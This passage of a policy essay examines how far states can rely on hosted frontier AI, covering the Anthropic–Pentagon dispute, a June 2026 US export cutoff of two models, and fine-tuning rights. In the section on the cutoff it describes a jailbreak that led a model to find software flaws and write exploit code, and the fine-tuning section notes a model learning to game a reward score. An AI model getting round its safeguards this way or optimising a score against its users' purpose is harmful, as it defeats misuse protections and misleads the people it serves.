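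The company's reason is serious. Anthropic's September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many small tasks in different sessions and accounts. A filter that checks one query at a time and then discards it will miss the pattern. It will also miss thieves who use a customer's stolen password. Anthropic adds that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

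The announcement also offered a compromise. Customers will be able to keep the stored conversations in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems will still search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but they will send warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee will need to read the conversations. The company planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn of 2026. Until then, eligible customers may use Fable models with zero retention, under an arrangement that Anthropic can change or withdraw. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

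Customers got a rule changed within three months, but they included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Few small-state ministries have that much bargaining power. The compromise mainly settles where the records are stored. The provider's software still has to read the conversations to search them, and the model has to read each prompt to answer it.

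### Servers inside the country

Governments often respond to these worries by asking for the service to run on their own territory. In the simplest version, the customer picks a region, such as Frankfurt, and the cloud company processes its queries there. Companies also sell "sovereign clouds", a term with no fixed meaning. It may mean only that data stay in the country or the EU. In stronger versions, local staff run the machines, a local company owns them, or the customer holds the encryption keys.

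*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) links demands for such clouds to one kind of sovereignty, a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders. A local server does much less for another kind, which is keeping outsiders from exercising authority inside the country. The paper compares the market for sovereign AI to Middle Eastern oil in the 20th century. The oil was on national territory, but foreign companies controlled it through concession agreements that gave them exclusive rights over land. The paper acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because AI companies present themselves as supplying a resource instead of extracting one.

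Of the six questions, local hosting mainly helps with who sees the data. But the answer also depends on the provider's nationality, not only on the server's location. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. Data is better protected in a cloud that a local company owns and runs, unless the model's developer needs access for its own monitoring.

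Local hosting gives a state less protection against losing the service. A local operator can keep the machines running, but the developer may still be able to end the licence, and the American order of June 2026 restricted foreign users wherever the servers were. Local hosting also doesn't change how the model was trained to behave. Yew and colleagues recount that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts the South Korean government's position. The same model in a Seoul data centre would have given the same answer. The episode encouraged South Korean efforts to build domestic language models.

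### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

American national security agencies avoid several of these dependencies. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used special Claude Gov models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts there, or alter or shut down a model once the department is using it. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. In these respects Claude Gov is closer to a copy in a secure facility than to an ordinary API.

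The usage policy still applied. It allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, both of which go beyond the commercial terms, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban, so the department was bound only by contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all the restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms into every AI services contract. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it, and gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production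 Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei (2026) refused the department's demands in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, at a scale the law had not foreseen. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He offered to do joint research on reliability, but the department did not accept. He also pointed out that the department's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

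On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and formalised it on 3 March. Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems within a week. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for AI on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

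The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was legal, partly because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and the court found no basis for believing that the company would sabotage them. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a separate case over the other designation was still under way in Washington.

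Anthropic lost that case on 25 September, when the appeals court ruled two to one that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law meant.

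The majority reasoned that the statute required no hostile intent and that it was reasonable to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the court thought it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

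On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided when he wrote on 20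 November.

The California ruling is more convincing on the charge of sabotage, because the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it and Anthropic cannot access the model afterwards. But the appeals court identified a real form of dependence, since any company that trains a model influences what it will refuse. A foreign defence ministry has at least as much reason to worry about this as the Pentagon does, because the Pentagon can at least summon the company's chief executive to a meeting.

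The dispute also shows that a usage policy can bind the host state, at least on paper. The Pentagon could not get Anthropic to remove the two limits, and it did not carry out its threat to compel the company. It could only change suppliers and punish Anthropic, and it gave its own departments 180 days to remove the company's products. The same policy would bind more tightly on an ordinary API, because the provider would also have filters, logs and the power to close the account.

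Anthropic's resistance should not reassure foreign governments much, because the surveillance limit protected Americans, and Amodei said in his statement that he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

### The six questions at this level

| Question | Ordinary hosted access | What a sovereign cloud changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the service? | The provider, any cloud company in between, and the host state | A local operator can keep the machines running, but the developer may still end the licence |
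| Who decides the permitted uses? | The provider, within the host state's laws; large customers can negotiate | Nothing, unless the contract says so |
| Who sees the data? | The provider's systems, and the host state if it makes a valid legal demand | Fewer foreigners, if a local company controls the machines and the monitoring |
| Who can adapt the model? | The provider; the state can change only its prompts, documents and software | Nothing |
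| Who sets its trained behaviour? | The provider | Nothing |
| Who gets the next model? | Customers the provider chooses | Nothing, and the local version may arrive later |

The last question already matters in the commercial market. Anyone with a suitable account can buy access to Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers the related model Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners.

Members of a joint project would partly own the provider, so they could in principle vote on the usage policy, but in MacAskill's plan the United States could probably set it alone. Anthropic could resist the Pentagon because it was a separate company and could go to court. A project with an American majority would be less independent, so the other members would need to make the usage policy one of the decisions that require broad agreement.

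## Can a state rely on hosted access not being withdrawn?

A vote on the usage policy would be of little help to a member of a joint project if the host state could forbid the service altogether. The US Commerce Department came close to doing that in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The ban lasted eighteen days and is the best evidence so far of what happens to a foreign government's access when its supplier's home state invokes national security.

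### The cutoff, day by day

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to sell openly, so it limited access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, who used it to repair weaknesses in their own code. By the start of June, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

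European officials worried about being left behind. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get access to Mythos. The next day Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than fifteen countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before starting. CPO Magazine listed ENISA among them, and ComplexDiscovery named fourteen of the countries, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported that Australia's national security agencies got access to Mythos Preview at about the same time.

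Also on 2 June, the White House published an executive order inviting AI developers to show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models count. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview before the preview".

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

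At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which republished Bloomberg's account. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. It left its other models running.

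Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

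Commerce lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 for users worldwide on Wednesday 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some accounts therefore date the end of the affair to 30 June and others to 1 July.

| Who | Model | Before 12 June | 12 to 25 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public, worldwide | Fable 5 | On sale from 9 June | Off | Off | Back on |
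| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | Some partners, from 9 June | Off | Back on for over 100 | On |
| Foreign Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 | Uncertain | Off | Off | Anthropic still consulting the US government |
| ENISA and Australian agencies | Mythos Preview | Admitted around the start of June | Outside the order as Anthropic described it, but reports conflict | Same | Same |

The last row needs some explanation. ACS reported that Washington had "pulled the plug" on the Australian agencies two weeks after they got access. But the agencies had Mythos Preview, whereas Lutnick had named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said that none of its other models was affected, which would mean the Preview stayed available. Lutnick also wrote more loosely of "the Mythos or Fable models", however, which might have worried a cautious legal department. The Australians may have kept the Preview and lost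 only the prospect of its successor. It is unclear whether ENISA's access had even begun, since the agency first had to pass the security checks.

The third row matters more for autonomy. After Commerce lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners. Foreign organisations were waiting for American consent that no published rule required, so a state that looked only at the legal texts would have thought its access was restored.

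### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited legal powers but did not explain the danger. Axios later reported the administration's account, which was that Amazon had raised concerns about a jailbreak and Anthropic had not responded seriously. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

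Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When it later tested this, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak, because applying that standard generally would stop every developer from releasing new models.

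An interested party ran these tests, though others could easily repeat them. If the results are roughly right, the order took little away from attackers. The government could have given a better argument for its caution. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using the more dangerous version, and a bypass that opens one small gap is evidence that others may exist. Anthropic itself expects someone to find a broader jailbreak eventually. But this would have been a reason to fix the safeguards quickly, and it doesn't explain why an Australian utility was a greater risk than an American one.

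Under the agreement between the two sides, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised designated American agencies earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the service passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Foreign customers therefore regained access to a slightly different product, on terms that Anthropic and the American government had negotiated without them.

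The damage was probably small for most ministries. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few governments can have come to depend on it, and the older Claude models kept working. The loss was more serious for organisations defending networks, which had fewer substitutes. Axios wrote that it had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The same order would do more damage a year after a model's release, if a tax authority had rebuilt its software around the model by then.

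### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce normally controls exports through published rules that apply to every company. Lutnick used a narrower tool, an "is informed" letter, to tell one company in confidence that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The government does not have to warn the company's customers or hear from them.

He relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A provision of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement where goods or technology might reach the military-intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia, but this does little to explain a ban that also covered Australia and Japan. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer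 Brown, there was no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

A more basic objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export. The regulations treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague, for example, the law may treat this as an export to Brazil. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who queries Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. That makes a query look more like buying a service than receiving technology.

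The Commerce Department itself had taken this view of cloud software, telling companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

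The best argument for Commerce's position is probably distillation. A rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so selling enough answers might amount to handing over the technology. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. Skilled people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation would make selling answers one.

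I find the objections persuasive, but none of them kept the models running. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours because it would have faced criminal liability if it refused. Legion LegalTech sued eleven days later, and the models came back a week after that through negotiation. A foreign government could not safely rely on a court victory to prevent another withdrawal, because Congress could pass the pending bill or Commerce could publish a more carefully drafted control. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a category in the export list that would suit such a control.

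### Why cloud customers lost the models too

Many governments buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but this made no difference under Lutnick's licence requirement in June. The requirement depended on the model and the recipient's nationality, regardless of which company sold the access. It also covered re-export and transfer within a country. On its wording, a German cloud company passing the model's answers from a Frankfurt server to a German ministry would have needed American permission, just as Anthropic did.

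An intermediary also makes it harder to know who the user is. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that a model may be built into a sales platform, a programming tool or an automated agent that passes on requests from staff of any nationality. The firm advised clients to look for every such connection, including software that automatically adopts the newest model. A ministry using such software could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June without deciding to, and found its program broken on the morning of 13 June.

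Cloud customers also waited longer for the models to return. On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms and promised to re-enable it on the three big clouds as quickly as possible.

Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, the order also cut off American businesses, which must have added to the pressure to settle. This gave foreigners some protection, but it will not last if the industry follows the advice to map its users by nationality. Once a provider can exclude foreigners within an hour without disconnecting anyone else, a government can order it to do so with little effect on its own voters.

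### Trusted partners

After the cutoff, several ideas circulated for preventing another one. Each involves a promise of access and has to be judged by who could make the United States keep that promise once it had decided its security was at stake.

Around the time of the G7 summit in Evian, France, in mid-June, one idea was to recognise allied governments and companies as "trusted partners" that would keep access to advanced American models when others lost it. Lutnick travelled to the summit with President Trump, and Amodei and other AI executives met the leaders. But according to RUSI, they did not discuss the order, and the meeting produced no firm outcome, only company remarks about collaboration and regulation. Trump said afterwards that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but the controls stayed in place until the end of the month.

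The annex to the letter of 26 June, which benefited American organisations, was the closest thing to a trusted-partner scheme that the United States put into practice. Under it, a French engineer employed by a listed American power company could use Mythos 5, while France's own cyber agency would have needed a licence.

Extending such a list to allied governments would save them from waiting at the back of the queue, and a company would know whom it could serve during a dispute. But the Commerce secretary would still write the list and could remove partners from it the next day, and they would have no procedure for contesting their removal. If a G7 agreement set out the criteria, an ally could at least complain that Washington had broken it. However, trade agreements usually contain a security exception, and the United States has long maintained that each country decides for itself when the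 exception applies.

RUSI argues that being named a trusted partner of the American government can be worth more to a company than staying independent of it. A provider with that incentive is unlikely to fight very hard to keep a foreign ministry's account open.

### Commercial parity and data-centre deals

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and middle powers, has suggested two bargains that rely more on interests than on trust. One is commercial parity, which in its simplest form would let allied customers buy any model that American companies can buy, at the same time and on the same terms.

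Parity with American customers would have changed little from 12 to 25 June, because nobody had either model. It would have mattered on 26 June, when American organisations got Mythos 5 back and foreign ones didn't. Its main value is in deterring restrictions. If Washington could cut off Australian hospitals only by cutting off American ones, it would think harder about whether a jailbreak justified doing so, and American customers would do much of the lobbying that allies cannot do themselves.

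The parity rule would fail where a government most wants an exception, though. The Commerce Department could declare that a model with strong hacking abilities is not an ordinary commercial product, or reserve it for "critical infrastructure" and define the term to mean American infrastructure. An ally could contest this effectively only if Congress had written parity into export law and given foreign customers the right to sue. The rule also would not cover models that no commercial customer can buy, which increasingly include the most capable ones.

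In the other bargain, an ally would offer American AI companies land, electricity and quick permits for data centres, and get assured access in return. The offer is valuable because the companies are short of computing capacity. Anthropic is considering Australia as one of a handful of possible sites for training data centres outside the United States, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, thinks hosting such infrastructure is very much in the country's interest.

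An ally that hosts an American developer's data centres could enforce the bargain itself to some extent. If Washington cut off Australian users, Canberra could restrict power to the data centres or tax them, which would immediately affect a company in the middle of a training run. Hosting a tenth of a developer's computing capacity would give a country more influence than hosting a sales office.

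This might not be enough. Retaliation would hurt the company, which might be on the ally's side, more than the department that issued the order. It would also discourage future investors. Seizing the building would not let Australia use the model, because an order like the one in June would forbid the operator to serve Australians even from a machine in Sydney. Turning off the electricity would stop the Americans from using that machine, but it would not make the machine available to anyone else. The threat might still deter a casual restriction, but perhaps nothing more.

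After the American tariff announcements of spring 2025, Microsoft pledged in a set of European commitments to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend service, according to RUSI. The pledge is useful and goes further than what most suppliers offer, but the company would normally have to obey the order while the judges considered the case. The June episode was over in less time than many courts need to schedule a hearing. Woodward and Rogoyski, who recommend negotiated access guarantees as one layer of a wider strategy, note that allied businesses and governments lost the models without any contractual remedy. Better contracts could provide compensation or help with moving to another supplier, but they could not oblige a company to continue service when doing so would be a crime.

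### What Pax Silica membership was worth

Many of the countries that lost access already belonged to Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI. Japan, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, as Lokmat Times reported, six months before the cutoff. Membership did not exempt them from Lutnick's letter, and as far as is known they received no warning.

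At the next summit, in Washington on 25 June, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity while both models were still off, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). By then the Pax Silica consortium included the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. The following day Lutnick restored American organisations' access to Mythos 5.

It may be unfair to judge the coalition by a guarantee it never offered. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual criticisms, that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and missing Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Officials who meet there regularly may resolve the next dispute faster, and allies could also use the forum to negotiate firmer commitments.

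On 15 November ten Pax Silica members, including Australia, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Its preamble, as Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces it, recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". It also reaffirms cooperation on protecting sensitive technology from "undue access", and names coercion and supply disruption as common problems. The signatories agreed to set up working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and security, and five have been proposed. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, a Hong Kong editorial, describes Pax Silica as a non-binding political declaration, so if Washington cut off a signatory again, that country could appeal to the declaration at the next meeting but could not enforce it.

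The signature changed little for Singapore. On 16 November, one day after Singapore signed, the Commerce Department released a rule that requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil.

### Access and licensing in early December 2026

The November rule is the most important recent change in American licensing, but it concerns computing hardware. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule is mainly meant to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American computing power in third countries. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to such companies. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, Commerce does not have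 to claim that renting a remote machine is itself an export.

The rule could still affect allies that build data centres to gain some independence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that chip suppliers must ask foreign operators about their customers, and that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The rule also covers operators who use the chips to train or supply models for companies in the restricted countries. A European data centre using American chips would have to account for its customers to American authorities through its supplier.

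The government still handles access to hosted models case by case. Lutnick withdrew the June requirement but kept the power to impose it, and he wrote in his second letter that he could adjust the scope of the controls if circumstances changed. The government can also influence access before a release without a formal order. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI offered a new model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Never receiving a model affects a foreign ministry much as losing access would, but it attracts less attention.

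Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that American lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman working with a Republican colleague on AI legislation, said in November that the government should not have withheld Mythos from Australia, Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and that Australia should get priority access. She thought the midterm elections might make the administration more flexible. Her position is promising for allies, but it is one member's view and not law.

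Meanwhile, access has widened, mostly because companies chose to widen it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model on all three major cloud platforms at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor. Access to the Mythos line still requires approval, and in September the vetted partners worked in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

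Hosted access has become valuable to NATO, but it depends on American goodwill. Before the alliance's July summit in Ankara, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was deciding which allies could use the most capable cyber models, and that the dispute would be discussed only in private. By November OpenAI was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cyber-defence models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NATO was using up to 300 billion tokens a month, roughly eleven times as many as the hypothetical labour ministry with 10,000 officials. OpenAI also has partnerships with ENISA and with the French, German and Polish cyber agencies, and Ukraine uses its tools to protect civilian infrastructure.

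None of these arrangements obliges the United States to leave the service on. The EU's AI Act does give its AI Office a binding right to access general-purpose models in order to evaluate them. The EU can therefore require an American company to let it inspect a model, but ENISA can use that model only if the company and, in practice, Washington agree.

A state can reasonably run translation or software maintenance on a hosted model if an older one could take over within a day, since the June order did not cover older models and competing suppliers sell similar ones. Relying on a hosted model for cyber defence is riskier. The newest model may be the only one that finds a flaw before an attacker does, and the abilities that make it valuable to a defender are also the most likely to prompt another order.

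A joint project's treaty could protect members better than any of these remedies if it dealt directly with the withdrawal of access. It could forbid the host state to restrict members' access without notice, require any emergency restriction to apply equally to the host's own users, and end the restriction after, say, thirty days unless the other founders agreed to extend it. To bind the United States in practice, Congress would have to write the same limits into export law, because a company that receives a letter from the Commerce secretary has to follow American law, whatever the treaty says. MacAskill's draft treaty contains no such limits. The other founders would have to ask for them while they could still withhold their money and chips.

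## What do fine-tuning rights add?

Even with a clause that kept the hosted service running, the members of a joint project would be using a model that someone else had trained. The labour ministry could send documents and instructions with each query, but these would not change the model. Fine-tuning rights would let the ministry train the model further, while the provider kept the weights.

### Training by example and training by reward

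In supervised fine-tuning, the ministry supplies examples of the work it wants. Each might pair an old appeal with a summary that a senior official wrote or corrected. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The ministry uploads them to Google's storage, chooses a base model and a region, and starts the job. It can hold some examples back to test the tuned model on appeals it wasn't trained on.

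The software then measures how probable the model considers each official summary. If x is an appeal, y is the official's summary and θ stands for the numbers that training may change, the job tries to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x),

where the sum runs over all the examples. L is large when the model gives the official's wording a low probability, and the software repeatedly adjusts θ to bring L down. The ministry can choose the number of epochs, or full passes through the examples. With too many, the model starts to reproduce the examples instead of the pattern behind them.

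For reinforcement fine-tuning, the ministry supplies prompts and a reward function instead of example answers. The reward function is a program or another AI model that scores the answers of the model being tuned. As Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains, the service then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Suppose the ministry awards one point for giving the correct appeal deadline and half a point for staying under 300 words. Four summaries of the same appeal score 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.75. A typical algorithm makes the two above-average summaries more likely and the two below-average ones less likely, with the largest changes for the best and the worst.

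Fine-tuning a model against a scoring function suits tasks where officials can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. But the training optimises the model for the score, whether or not a higher score serves the ministry's purpose. If the function counts references to statutes, the model may learn to add needless references to its summaries.

### How an adapter works

If a provider changed all of a model's weights for every customer, it would have to store and run a full copy of the model for each one. Providers can avoid this by leaving the original weights alone and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The best-known kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA.

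Take one matrix W with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, which makes 100 million parameters. Training produces two narrow matrices, B with 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 10,000 columns. The tuned model then uses

W′ = W + BA.

A and B each hold 160,000 numbers, so the adapter adds 320,000 parameters, or 0.32% of the original. Their product has the same shape as W and can shift every entry in it, but only in patterns that B's 16 columns and A's 16 rows can produce. Given an input of 10,000 numbers, A reduces it to 16 numbers and B expands those into a correction to W's output. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. A larger adapter can handle more complex tasks, but it needs more examples and longer training.

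At two bytes per number, W takes up 200 megabytes and the adapter takes up 0.64. The provider can keep one copy of the base model running and add the right adapter to each customer's queries.

Google nevertheless charges 1.5 times the base price for queries to tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards. Customers may recover some of the extra cost because, as Google Cloud points out, tuning lets them drop long instructions and examples from their prompts. If a query and its answer total 3,000 tokens, as at the labour ministry, and every token costs the same, they would have to cut 1,000 tokens to keep the bill unchanged.

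### Who holds the adapter, and for how long

The adapter stays with the provider. When Google finishes a tuning job, the customer receives the address of the tuned model on Google's servers and sends its queries there. The customer can encrypt the stored files with its own key but still can't run the model anywhere else.

Even a copy of the adapter would be of little use to the ministry, because B and A are corrections to one particular W. The corresponding matrix in the provider's next model may have a different size. Even if the size is the same, the numbers in it will have different roles, so the old correction would probably make the model worse. The ministry has to repeat the training on the new model, if the provider allows it.

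The provider also controls the training data. The examples pass through its machines, so it can scan them, refuse the job, or test the tuned model before anyone can use it. A justice ministry that wants to train a model on criminal cases therefore has to give the provider an organised selection of its files. Models can also memorise training text, and an official might later extract details of a case he has no right to see. The ministry should remove names before training and restrict who can query the tuned model.

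If the provider closes the account or the host state bans the service, the ministry loses the adapter too. It keeps its examples, reward function and test cases, which are probably worth more than the adapter. It can use them to tune another supplier's model, or an open-weight model on its own computers.

Customers also lose their tuned models when the provider retires the base model. For models launched on Amazon's cloud since September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period, usually six months, during which customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs. They can keep using versions they have already tuned, but may lose access after 15 days without use, so a tax authority that needs its model only in filing season could lose it between seasons. Customers can keep access beyond the end date only through a private arrangement with the model's developer.

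A joint project could treat its members better at little cost. Its treaty could require the project to repeat each member's fine-tuning on the new model, and give the member time to test the result, before retiring the old one. Fine-tuning on 500 examples takes very little compute compared with training the model itself.

### Which models customers can tune at the end of 2026

Ordinary customers can't fine-tune the most capable models from the leading American companies, and their choice narrowed during 2026.

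| Provider | Newest closed model open to tuning | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | New jobs only for active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | Retired |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning on offer |

OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new users on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also excluded customers who had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Tuned models shut down with their base models, and GPT-4.1 shuts down on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tuned it on the last permitted day would have little more than a week to use the result. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that shutdown, although it generally promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

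Bengio and colleagues gave GPT-5 as their example of a model that customers could fine-tune through an API. But developers discussing the closure in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement fine-tuning only for the older reasoning model o4-mini.

Anthropic never offered customers much fine-tuning. When fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, its most compact model, became generally available in November 2024, Amazon ran the only managed service for it, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Haiku as the only Claude model customers could tune, and only in one American region. Amazon retired it there on 10 September, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*.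 That seems to have left ordinary customers with no Claude model to tune.

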